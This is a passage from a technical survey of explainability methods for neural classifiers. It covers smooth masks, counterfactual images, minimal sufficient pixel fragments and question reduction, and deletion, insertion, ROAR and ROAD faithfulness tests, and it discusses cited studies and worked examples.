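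The second term strongly favours compact regions. Deleting a 10-by-10 block of mask points creates 40 boundaries between deleted and kept neighbours, while deleting 100 isolated points creates 400. The scattered mask is the better solution only if it lowers the output by at least $360\,\lambda_2$ more than the block does.

When Fong and Vedaldi searched without these restrictions, they found swirls on the cup and artefacts in the sky beside the pole. These were correct solutions to the unrestricted problem, which was to lower the network's output by altering the image as little as possible. It would be a mistake to read the sky mask as the network's evidence for the pole, because the pattern drawn on the sky may have worked as an attack.

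The swirls on the cup are harder to judge, because they might have been an attack too or might have removed fine detail that the network uses to recognise cups. The smoothness penalty rules out both kinds of mask. A smooth mask therefore shows accurately how the network responds to coarse deletions, but not whether the network also depends on fine detail.

### Counterfactual images that borrow another network's geometry

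A counterfactual explanation shows an altered input that the classifier would have classified differently. The usual search minimises a distance from the original plus a classification loss, which is also how attackers find adversarial examples. For a brittle classifier, the nearest image that is classified differently normally looks the same as the original. Boundary-based attributions can use such an image as their baseline, but it does not show a viewer what would turn a cat into a dog.

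Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use three networks to get a visible change. The classifier being explained, $f$, is an ordinary one, usually a VGG-19. A StyleGAN generator $g$ produces images from latent codes $z$, which are short lists of numbers. An adversarially trained ResNet-50, with layer activations $h_k$, measures distance.

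1. Encode the original photograph as $z_0$ and a real photograph of the target class as $z_T$, and join the codes by a line of intermediate points.
2. Adjust the intermediate points until the robust network's activations change as smoothly as possible, by minimising
$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\big\|^2$$
where $w_k$ balances the layers and $\delta t = 1/T$.
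3. Release the endpoint and minimise $E + \lambda\,\ell(f(g(z_T)), y')$, where $\ell$ is the classification loss for the target class $y'$. At intervals, move the endpoint to the closest point on the path that $f$ already assigns to the target class.

The classifier $f$ is not used in step 2. Two classifiers that both accept the same starting photographs get the same route from cat to dog, even if one relies on ears and the other on invisible texture. $f$ influences the path only in step 3, by affecting where it ends. The generator supplies the appearance, and the robust network largely determines which changes count as small.

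On animal photographs, $f$ assigned the target label to 95 per cent of the final images, so they do provide some true information about $f$. They also looked more realistic and stayed perceptually closer to the originals than the images from four earlier methods. But when a cat's ears, muzzle and fur all change together, a viewer cannot tell from the image which change mattered to $f$, or whether $f$ responded to a faint pattern that the generator changed at the same time.

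Zaher and colleagues write that their geometry penalises brittle directions, but under their formula it seems to penalise small changes in those directions very little. An adversarial perturbation that fools an ordinary classifier should barely alter a robust network's activations, so it adds little to $E$. The generator and the start from a real photograph of the target class must therefore be the main things keeping adversarial examples away.

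One of their own experiments suggests the same thing. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.0001, only 37 per cent of endpoints kept the target label. They then compared settings on the images that kept it under every setting. At this small $\lambda$, the average LPIPS distance between those images and the originals was only 0.05, less than the 0.07 average for a single step on the method's usual path. That is very little change for turning a cat into a dog, so some of these images may have been adversarial examples.

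Another comparison distinguishes realism added by the explanation method from realism due to the classifier. Zaher and colleagues applied a simpler search, without robust geometry, to an ordinary classifier and a robust one. The images for the robust classifier were much more realistic than those for the ordinary one, but less realistic than those the full method produced for an ordinary classifier. The generator is the only outside component in the simpler search, so the improvement reflects a difference between the classifiers. The full method makes the images more realistic without making the classifier less brittle.

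Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, draw the same distinction for counterfactuals, which they call plausible if they resemble real examples of the target class and faithful if they are consistent with what the model has learned about that class. They warn that a model can have plausible counterfactuals and still be highly vulnerable to implausible ones. To address this, they generate counterfactuals during training and penalise the model when these differ from real examples. This made counterfactuals up to 90 per cent less implausible and improved robustness to attack. As with the smoothed ReLU, getting better explanations meant changing the model.

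### Filters that users know about and filters they do not

Ilyas and colleagues objected that visual priors hide evidence the model uses, and cited SmoothGrad as an example. One reply is that an explanation need not include everything, and that a filtered map can still be accurate for a narrower question if its users know how it was filtered.

| Method | What users need to know | What the result can answer |
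|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | The noise level | Which pixels raise the score on average over noisy copies? |
| Guided backpropagation | The backward pass drops negative signals | No exact question about a deep network's score |
| Smooth mask | The resolution, the penalties and the replacement for deleted parts | Which compact region lowers the output when deleted? |
| Steered counterfactual | The generator and the network that measures distance | Which image that the generator can draw, close by the other network's standard, gets the other answer? |

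The reply works for SmoothGrad and smooth masks, which measure specific things, namely how the network responds to noise or to deletions. A radiologist who wants to know whether a network relied on the lung or on a label in the corner may need no more detail than a smooth mask gives. But it fails when a user wants to know whether slight changes to the input could overturn the network's answer, because the filter removes that sensitivity from the explanation.

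Users also can't tell from the filter's name how much it removed. For masks, an explainer could report the effect of the best unrestricted mask alongside that of the smooth one. If altering a hundred scattered pixels lowers the output as much as blurring half the animal, users would know that the smooth mask shows only part of what affects the output, even though the scattered pixels might be an attack.

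Grad-CAM's low resolution acts as a filter that users easily overlook. On a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 is a 7 by 7 grid, so the map consists of 49 numbers stretched over 50,176 pixels. The map is therefore always smooth, even if the network relies on fine detail. On the ImageNet networks that Mehrpanah and colleagues tested, Grad-CAM had the largest explanation gap of any method.

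This smoothness also raises Grad-CAM's similarity scores, because smooth blobs score as similar even when they come from very different networks. Ye and Farnia found that the Grad-CAM maps of their two separately trained networks had a structural similarity of 0.872, where 1 means identical, against 0.163 for gradient maps. Yet the 500 brightest pixels of the Grad-CAM maps had an overlap of only 0.110. The overlap figure is slightly unfair to Grad-CAM, since 500 pixels fill less than half of one grid cell and the method cannot locate anything that precisely. In the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, Grad-CAM's structural similarity to the original maps stayed as high as guided backpropagation's, although they judged that Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed.

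A coarser map can sometimes be less misleading. In the artificial problem with 10,000 faint coordinates, the most accurate classifier's map shows the animal's ears about fifty times brighter than a typical faint pixel. Adding up the scores within 25 equal blocks reduces the contrast to about five to one. The coarse map more accurately shows how much evidence lies outside the ears, but it still cannot show what that evidence is.

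## Fragments that satisfy the classifier but mean nothing to people

Fong and Vedaldi's masks show how little of a photograph has to be removed before a network stops recognising the object. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) instead looks for the features that are enough to preserve a classifier's decision. It defines a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the classifier's confidence above a chosen threshold when every other feature is masked. Anyone can check that a subset is sufficient by running the classifier on it, but to a person the subset may look like a handful of coloured dots.

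### Removing features until no more can go

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives its answer on the full input, and let $x_S$ be the input with only the features in $S$ left and all others set to their average over the dataset. The aim is a small $S$ with $f(x_S) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. Trying every subset would take too long, so the search is greedy:

1. Mask each remaining feature in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest.
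2. Repeat until nothing is left, recording the order.
3. Starting from the blank input, restore features in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

Step 2 continues until all features are masked because the confidence can fall below the threshold and then recover. For a CIFAR-10 image of 1,024 pixels, this takes about 525,000 runs of the network. Masking any one feature of the resulting fragment would lower the confidence below $\tau$, but the image may contain a smaller fragment that also meets the threshold.

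An input can contain several fragments, and the search finds the others by masking the first and starting again. If the confidence is the highest output of several detectors, each with its own group of pixels, every detector that reaches the threshold yields its own fragment. If the confidence is the lowest output instead, the only fragment contains all the groups.

Some fragments are meaningful. Carter and colleagues also looked for fragments that satisfy networks predicting where certain proteins bind to DNA, and these fragments matched the known binding patterns better than those from rival methods.

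### A few dozen pixels

Photographs gave stranger results. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for fragments that three kinds of CIFAR-10 network would classify with at least 99 per cent confidence. The fragments averaged 2.2 to 2.5 per cent of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. For Inception v3 on ImageNet, they used a faster search that masks 100 pixels at a time, and a threshold of 90 per cent. Those fragments averaged 9.1 per cent of the image, and many of their pixels lay near its borders. The fragment for a pizza was mostly the plate's outline and the table, and the one for a traffic light was sky.

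Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to people. To compare networks with people, they kept the 5 per cent of pixels that survived the search longest, about 51 per image.

| Input | Accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on full images | Accuracy of a new ResNet18 trained on such inputs |
|---|---|---|
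| Full CIFAR-10 images | 95.2% | – |
| 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1% | 51.3% |

The original network was on average 1.6 percentage points more confident on the fragments than on the full images. Four volunteers classified 100 of the fragments and got 19.2 per cent right, where chance is 10 per cent. Their accuracy was 40.0 per cent when they saw 30 per cent of the pixels and 68.2 per cent when they saw half. The volunteers saw no training images, so it is fairer to compare them with the original network, which was not trained on fragments either, than with the new networks, which were.

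### Questions cut to one or two words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had already found something similar in text. Their method, input reduction, deletes the least important word again and again for as long as the model's answer stays the same. It has no confidence threshold. The importance of word $x_i$ is the confidence lost by deleting it,

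$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

which they approximated with the gradient. To find the shortest versions, they also explored several deletion orders at once.

They shortened only one part of the input in each of three tasks. In SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, they shortened the question. In SNLI, where it decides whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, they shortened the second sentence. In VQA, where it answers a question about a picture, they shortened the question.

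| Task | Words left | People's score, full input | People's score, reduced input | Words left after fine-tuning | People's score, reduced input after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 5.0 | 51.6 |
| SNLI (entailment / neutral / contradiction) | 1.5 | 76.4 / 55.4 / 76.2 | 27.7 / 52.7 / 60.6 | 2.2 | 32.4 / 50.5 / 63.9 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 | 2.9 | 51.9 |

The scores are percentages correct, except in SQuAD, where an answer that overlaps the right one earns partial credit.

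In one SQuAD paragraph, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model answered "Stanford University" at every step below. Its two confidence figures are for the answer's start and end positions.

| Question | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
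| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Deleting the first word, "Broncos", makes the question unanswerable because nobody can tell which team it is about, yet the model's confidence hardly changes. This deletion is the most informative one because the rest of the question is still intact. It shows that the model did not need the word "Broncos" to select Stanford, though the model may still use team names when they are present. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would help to test this. If the answer changed to San Jose State, the model would be using the name when there is one and falling back on a default answer when there is none.

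As more words are deleted, the input moves further from the original question and the importance scores change. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. The remaining words may therefore not be the ones that mattered at the start.

Some reduced inputs are also less absurd than they look, because the model still receives the paragraph or picture that goes with the question. The VQA model answered "yellow" when the question "What color is the flower?" was reduced to "flower?". Someone looking at a yellow flower might well guess the same.

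### Enough is not the same as responsible

The features in a fragment are enough to produce the classifier's answer when the rest of the input is blank, but they may not be what produced it on the full input. The artificial problem with 10,000 faint coordinates shows how large this difference can be. The classifier that weighs all the faint coordinates correctly and ignores the animal's ears has log-odds of $0.06 \sum_i x_i$ for $y = +1$, so it is 99 per cent confident once the coordinates add up to about 77. In a typical picture with $y = +1$ they add up to 300, and the classifier is almost certain.

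If we keep only 25 of the picture's 10,000 coordinates, we can set the rest to their average, which is zero. The 25 largest add up to about 78, so a quarter of one per cent of the picture is a sufficient fragment for $+1$. But the 25 most negative add up to about −77 and on their own make the classifier 99 per cent confident of $-1$, so the same picture contains a sufficient fragment for each answer. The classifier decided by adding up 10,000 small contributions, and neither fragment shows this. A search for fragments picks out the coordinates where random variation was largest.

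Real images can also contain several fragments that are each enough to produce the same answer. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) divided photographs into small regions and found between three and six separate sufficient sets in each of its examples. Cats' eyes and ears recurred among these sets. If either the ears or the eyes alone are enough, neither is the only reason for the answer.

The same gap appears with language models. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on the answer choices alone scored 51 per cent on a ten-choice visual benchmark without seeing the picture or the question. The choices therefore contain a good deal of information about the correct answer, though the paper notes that a model that also sees the question does not necessarily use that shortcut.

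### What new networks learn from the fragments

Carter and colleagues trained a new network only on fragments, and it classified the fragments of unseen images with 95.0 per cent accuracy. They conclude that the fragments contain genuine statistical patterns in the dataset that other networks can learn, rather than quirks of one overconfident network.

The new network can also succeed by using the positions of the kept pixels rather than their values. In both the training and test images, the search selected pixels that support the original network's answer, so their positions can reveal that answer. If the search kept pixels on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, a new network could tell the two apart even if every kept pixel were the same grey. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) demonstrates that the shape of a mask alone can leak the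 class. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, describe the same problem in methods that train one network to select features and another to predict from them. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a condition for avoiding it: the kept values should support the same prediction whether a selector picked them or they were picked at random.

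Carter and colleagues' supplementary results suggest that a network's choice of pixels leaks a lot of information about its predictions. A ResNet20, a smaller network than the ResNet18, got 92.5 per cent right when trained on full images. When trained on a twentieth of the pixels, chosen by a ResNet18, it got 94.9 per cent right, almost exactly the ResNet18's own accuracy on those fragments. The improvement can only have come from how the ResNet18 chose the pixels. In the reverse pairing, a ResNet18 trained on a ResNet20's fragments dropped from 95.2 to 92.5 per cent, the ResNet20's level. Training on fragments with all the kept pixels painted one colour would measure how much their positions reveal.

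The relabelled-data experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gives stronger evidence on this point, because its new networks had to classify unmodified photographs. Carter and colleagues tested a ResNet18 trained on fragments on full photographs, and it classified 20.9 per cent correctly, compared with 26.1 per cent for one trained on random pixels. They caution that full images are unfamiliar to such a network, so the low figure does not prove that the fragments contained nothing useful.

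The colours of the kept pixels carry some information. Randomly chosen pixels cannot reveal the class through their positions, yet they still allowed 51.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a newly trained Inception v3 reached 64.5 per cent with a random tenth of the pixels, 71.4 per cent with a selected tenth and 77.2 per cent with full images. Much of the ImageNet result therefore reflects the redundancy of photographs, which lets a network trained on sparse pixels classify most images even when the pixels are chosen at random.

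Other ordinary networks mostly fail on the fragments. One ResNet18 classified its own CIFAR-10 fragments with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, reached 25.8 per cent. If the fragments contained strong evidence that any good network uses, the second should have done much better. On text, by contrast, a model with another architecture gave the same answer as the original for 81.3 per cent of 150 reduced SNLI inputs, though chance agreement is also more common with three possible answers than with ten.

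### Too confident, or too easily changed

Adversarial examples reveal that a classifier can change its answer when the input hardly changes, while fragments reveal the opposite fault, that it can keep its answer when nearly the whole input changes. A classifier can have one fault without the other. Suppose a corner pixel is nearly black in every cat photograph and nearly white in every dog photograph, and a classifier uses only that pixel. No small change can fool it, but the pixel is a sufficient fragment, and nobody would recognise a dog from it. Consistent with this, Carter and colleagues also found meaningless fragments in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, although they show examples and give no average size.

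They also stress that, unlike an attack, a fragment consists of unaltered pixels from a real photograph. But the masking alters all the other pixels, and there are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose which 51 of 1,024 pixels to keep. The search looks for a choice that keeps the confidence high, so some fragments may result more from this freedom of choice than from how the network processes ordinary photographs. The masked images are also unfamiliar inputs to the network.

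Overconfidence accounts for part of the effect. When Carter and colleagues rescaled a ResNet18's probabilities to match its real accuracy, the average fragment grew from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent of the image. For a third network, VGG16, the average grew from 2.2 to 8.3 per cent, but the network could still reach 99 per cent confidence on only 23 test images, down from 9,048.

Two other remedies, averaging several networks and input dropout, also enlarged the fragments. Input dropout blanks a random fifth of the pixels in training and testing. It lowered a ResNet18's accuracy from 95.2 to 94.2 per cent on ordinary images but raised it from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. Carter and colleagues take larger fragments as a sign of less overinterpretation, because their volunteers did better with more pixels. That inference is doubtful for averaged networks. They report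 that the individual networks respond to different fragments and that the average needs several at once, so a larger fragment could just be several meaningless ones put together.

Feng and colleagues treated overconfidence directly. They fine-tuned their models to be accurate on full inputs $x$ and as uncertain as possible on reduced inputs $\tilde{x}$, by maximising

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big),$$

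where $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. Before fine-tuning, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", with a confidence of 0.91. Afterwards it shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect. Accuracy on full inputs changed by less than a percentage point in all three tasks. The models had learned to doubt fragments, but they may have gone on answering full questions from the same evidence as before.

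### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either study in full on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work on images is *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025), which looked for minimal sufficient sets of pixels in 15 ImageNet networks, some with about a billion parameters. The average set covered 5 to 25 per cent of the image, and the largest networks tended to need the least. The paper did not retrain networks on the sets or test people on them. It notes that sets found by its method nearly always lie inside or overlap the outline a person would draw around the object.

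The search method may explain much of the contrast with the scattered dots. Kelly and colleagues begin by masking large blocks and then divide the useful ones, which favours compact regions. Both studies include an Inception v3. Kelly and colleagues required only that its top answer stay the same, and the average set was 24 per cent of the image. Carter and colleagues required 90 per cent confidence, which should require more of the image, but they needed only 9 per cent. The two groups used different images, but such a large difference in the unexpected direction suggests that fragment size depends as much on the search as on the network. The studies also differ on misclassified images, which had smaller fragments in Carter and colleagues' study and slightly larger ones in Kelly and colleagues'.

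More recent masks look sensible and carry over between networks. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) selected the best tenth of the pixels for one vision transformer, which retained 58.8 per cent of its probability for the correct class when given only those pixels. A convolutional network given the same pixels retained 53.6 per cent.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) tested language models by shortening a worked example that teaches them to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters still produced the right formulas when the example had lost an average of 65 per cent of its characters. The remaining text was a readable skeleton of labels and formulas, not a meaningless fragment like "did". However, the study tested only one prompt for one task, and the models had to reproduce an exact format, which a meaningless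 fragment could hardly convey.

Models that answer questions about pictures provide a rougher test. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) randomly discarded three quarters of the image data that two such models receive, and their accuracy at saying whether an object was present fell by only about 3 per cent. A person could probably spot many objects in a quarter of a picture too. When the picture is removed altogether, the results depend on the questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six models answered 40 to 69 per cent of the basic questions correctly with the picture and 5 to 9 per cent without it. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models, which included GPT-5.5, was right without the picture on 46 per cent of 4,751 questions. Many of those correct answers could have been lucky guesses, since five models guessing at random would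 have reached 70 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, where the actual figure was 61.

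## Testing faithfulness when removing pixels can itself fool the model

The searches for fragments masked pixels to find out how few a classifier needs. Removal tests also mask pixels, but they do it to grade an attribution map, because deleting the most important pixels should hurt the classifier most. A brittle classifier responds to much more than the loss of the evidence in the deleted pixels, but the tests assume that this loss is all it responds to.

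### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave removal tests the form that most later work adopted. Let $x^{(q)}$ be the image after a neutral value, such as mid-grey, has replaced the fraction $q$ of pixels with the highest scores. The deletion curve plots the probability of the class against $q$, and the deletion score is the area under it:

$$A_{\text{del}} = \int_0^1 P_c\big(x^{(q)}\big)\, dq$$

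In the deletion test, a small area under the probability curve counts as good. The area is 0.5 if the probability falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the whole image is removed, and 0.05 if it falls in a straight line to 0 over the first tenth of the pixels. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred canvas and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area counts as good.

Both tests exclude human judgement, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, but any way of filling in the missing pixels can affect the result. If the pixels restored to a plain canvas happen to form an oval, the network may classify the image as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore insert pixels into a blurred copy of the photograph, which raised every method's score. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good network can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings, and they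 write that deletion aims "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", which is also the aim of an adversarial attack.

The two tests also prefer different maps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion scores improve as a map gets sharper and insertion scores improve as it spreads out. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports that blurring its maps improved their insertion scores and worsened their deletion scores. Blurring a finished map adds no information about the network, so at least part of each score reflects the texture of the map. Both scores also vary with how confident a network is in general, as Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) found in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*

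### Unfamiliar images and targeted deletions

A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent after the researchers replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs with the same proportion of pixels missing reached 63.53 per cent. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the original network could not use it.

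One precaution is to delete fewer pixels, and *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) stops at 15 per cent for this reason. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion because deletion at least starts from a real image.

Deleting a small part of an image can still change its classification when the pixels are selected using the attribution map. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, recounted in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), hiding about 4 per cent of the pixels was enough. Petsiuk and colleagues' own attribution method hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the network's confidence in each result. They built those masks from coarse, smoothly enlarged grids, partly because masking pixels independently "may cause adversarial effects". Their deletion test lacks this protection because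 it removes whichever pixels the map under test ranks highest, and in a grainy gradient map those pixels will be scattered.

*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* derives its maps from adversarial changes to the image. These maps had noticeably better deletion scores than every rival in the comparison, but only tied for third on insertion. This could mean that they are the most faithful maps, but we would also expect it if deletion favors maps that find the places where a network is easiest to fool.

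### Two hundred coordinates out of ten thousand

We can tell these possibilities apart in the artificial problem with 10,000 faint coordinates, because we know the correct attribution exactly. For the classifier that outputs the sign of the average, a typical picture with $y = +1$ has coordinates that add up to 300, so its score is 0.03. Gradient times input gives each coordinate its true share of that score, $x_i / 10{,}000$.

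Now delete the 2 per cent of coordinates with the largest contributions by setting them to zero, their average over the data. The largest 2 per cent of values from a normal distribution lie on average 2.42 standard deviations above its mean, so these 200 coordinates average about 2.45:

$$\frac{300 - 200 \times 2.45}{10{,}000} \approx -0.02$$

The targeted deletion flips the classifier's answer on about 97 per cent of pictures, and deleting around 113 targeted coordinates is enough to bring a typical score down to zero. Deleting 200 coordinates at random removes only $200 \times 0.03 = 6$ from the total and leaves a score of about 0.029.

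This map scores very well on the deletion test. If the classifier reports the correct probabilities, with log-odds of $0.06\sum_i x_i$, the area under the deletion curve is about 0.01, compared with 0.96 for a random order. The insertion test hardly distinguishes the two orders, with areas of almost exactly 1 for the map's order and 0.96 for the random one.

Yet the 200 deleted coordinates carry no more information about the class than any other 200, because all 10,000 are equally reliable. The classifier also weights them equally. The deleted coordinates had an average value of 2.45, of which 0.03 came from the label and the rest from chance. In another picture of the same class, they would contribute about 0.0006 to the score, and the map would highlight a different 200.

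The test confirms that those values added 0.049 to this score, as the map indicated, because removing them lowered it by that amount. But it does not locate the evidence for the class, which is spread evenly over the picture. For a linear score, the 200 coordinates ranked highest by gradient times input are also the 200 that lower the score most when set to zero. The deletion test has therefore carried out the strongest possible attack of that kind, and the steep curve does not prove that the classifier "looks at" those pixels.

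Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, found something similar in real networks by optimising the insertion score directly. They optimised a nested series of masks to maximise the class score at every stage of insertion. The resulting maps had the best insertion scores on every network they tested, but were fragmented and noisy. The same optimisation could also elicit the target class from all-black images.

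To see whether these maps worked through the same internal features as the original prediction, they switched off channels in a late layer, one at a time, until the network's probability for the intact photograph had fallen below half its former value. Then they repeated the insertion test with those channels still off and computed

$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}$$

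For the optimised maps, $\rho$ was about 0.79 to 0.82. The intact photograph keeps less than half its probability under this treatment, so the partial images depended much less on those channels than the photograph did. A high insertion score can thus come from pixels that produce a high probability in a different way from the full photograph. Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would push internal activations further from their values on the original photograph. This lowers the insertion score somewhat but makes the maps more coherent.

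### Retraining after every removal

Hooker and colleagues' answer to unfamiliar images is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a chosen fraction of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
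4. Repeat for other fractions, and compare the results with those of removing pixels at random.

The new network was trained on images with grey pixels, so these pixels no longer cause errors just by being unfamiliar. If its accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels probably held information that the others did not. This test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets from three collections of photographs and trained five networks on each.

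Input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets, although each had appeared to work without retraining. SmoothGrad did no better. Two related methods, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

These results do not show that gradients are a poor guide to what a network uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the maps, and that redundancy can make a correct explanation score badly. If a network relies on a dog's ears but could have used the muzzle equally well, deleting the ears does not lower the retrained network's accuracy. They argue that removing several different fractions of the pixels will reveal this, because accuracy drops abruptly once the last redundant copy is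 gone. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly duplicates, so scattered deletions leave most of the duplicates in place, while the two successful methods appeared to remove whole objects. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) therefore warns against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommends reporting each map's total variation, a measure of how abruptly its scores change from pixel to pixel.

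In the artificial problem, the same map scores nearly perfectly on deletion but poorly on ROAR, because the deleted coordinates seem hardly to matter after retraining. Once the 200 largest contributions are gone, pictures with $y = +1$ average about −0.02 and pictures with $y = -1$ average about +0.02, so the original classifier is right less than 3 per cent of the time. A retrained linear classifier learns the opposite rule, answering $+1$ when the average is negative, and is right about 97 per cent of the time. A more flexible one could do better still, because a picture originally classified as $+1$ now has no values above about 2.1 but still has roughly 170 below −2.1.

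### Filling the gaps less conspicuously

In that example, the deletion itself revealed the original answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* measures a related leak in photographs, where a retrained network can infer the answer from the shape of the mask formed by the missing pixels. When it does, accuracy does not fall, so a good attribution map gets a low score.

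The paper breaks the result of the test into parts using mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With $C$ the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the filled-in image,

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The test measures the left-hand side. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask leaks by itself, and the last offsets this leak when the mask is hard to detect in the filled-in image. If every missing pixel has the same conspicuous colour, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the last term is zero and the test result includes the whole leak. This leak can be large. On CIFAR-10, a network that saw only the masks from one attribution method, with no pixel values, reached nearly 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85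 per cent for full images.

The proposed repair, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of 4 diagonal neighbours}) + \text{noise}$$

Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves the equations together. The noise stops a network from recognising filled pixels as exact averages. The effect on consistency was considerable. Different versions of the test each ranked eight attribution methods, and the comparison below uses rank correlations between these rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

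| Versions compared | One fixed colour | Noisy averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first or least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, one smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked last of four methods if the most important pixels were removed first, but ranked first if the least important were. When noisy averages filled the gaps instead, retraining the model made little difference to the ranking, so ROAD skips retraining. This cut the time needed to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

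Versions of a test can agree and still share a fault. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* extends its caution to ROAD. Replacing a deleted pixel with an average of its neighbours removes fine detail and keeps gradual changes of brightness, so we may learn little from the test about a single pixel whose neighbours nearly reproduce it. Averaging also does not counter targeted deletion in the artificial problem, where the coordinates are independent. The neighbours of a deleted value average close to zero, and the score still ends at about −0.02.

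*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) tests maps by replacing deletion with small changes from the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which leave the image looking natural. To a first approximation, changing pixel $i$ by $\epsilon$ with this attack raises the loss by $\epsilon\,|\partial J/\partial x_i|$, so changing pixels in order of the loss gradient's magnitude does the most damage. The images are more realistic, but for a brittle classifier the test tends to favour gradient maps by construction.

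### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, dispute the usual account of why unfamiliar inputs are a problem. They argue that, for one trained model, there is no ambiguity about why its confidence dropped, because the model was responding to the replacement of some features. They object instead that this response may not reflect what the model learned from data, which is what people expect an explanation to show. Suppose a language model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and the word is replaced with a special mask symbol. Every test of importance then compares the model's output for the word with its output for the symbol alone. Because the symbol never appeared while the model was learning the task, the comparison depends on things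 like the model's random starting weights.

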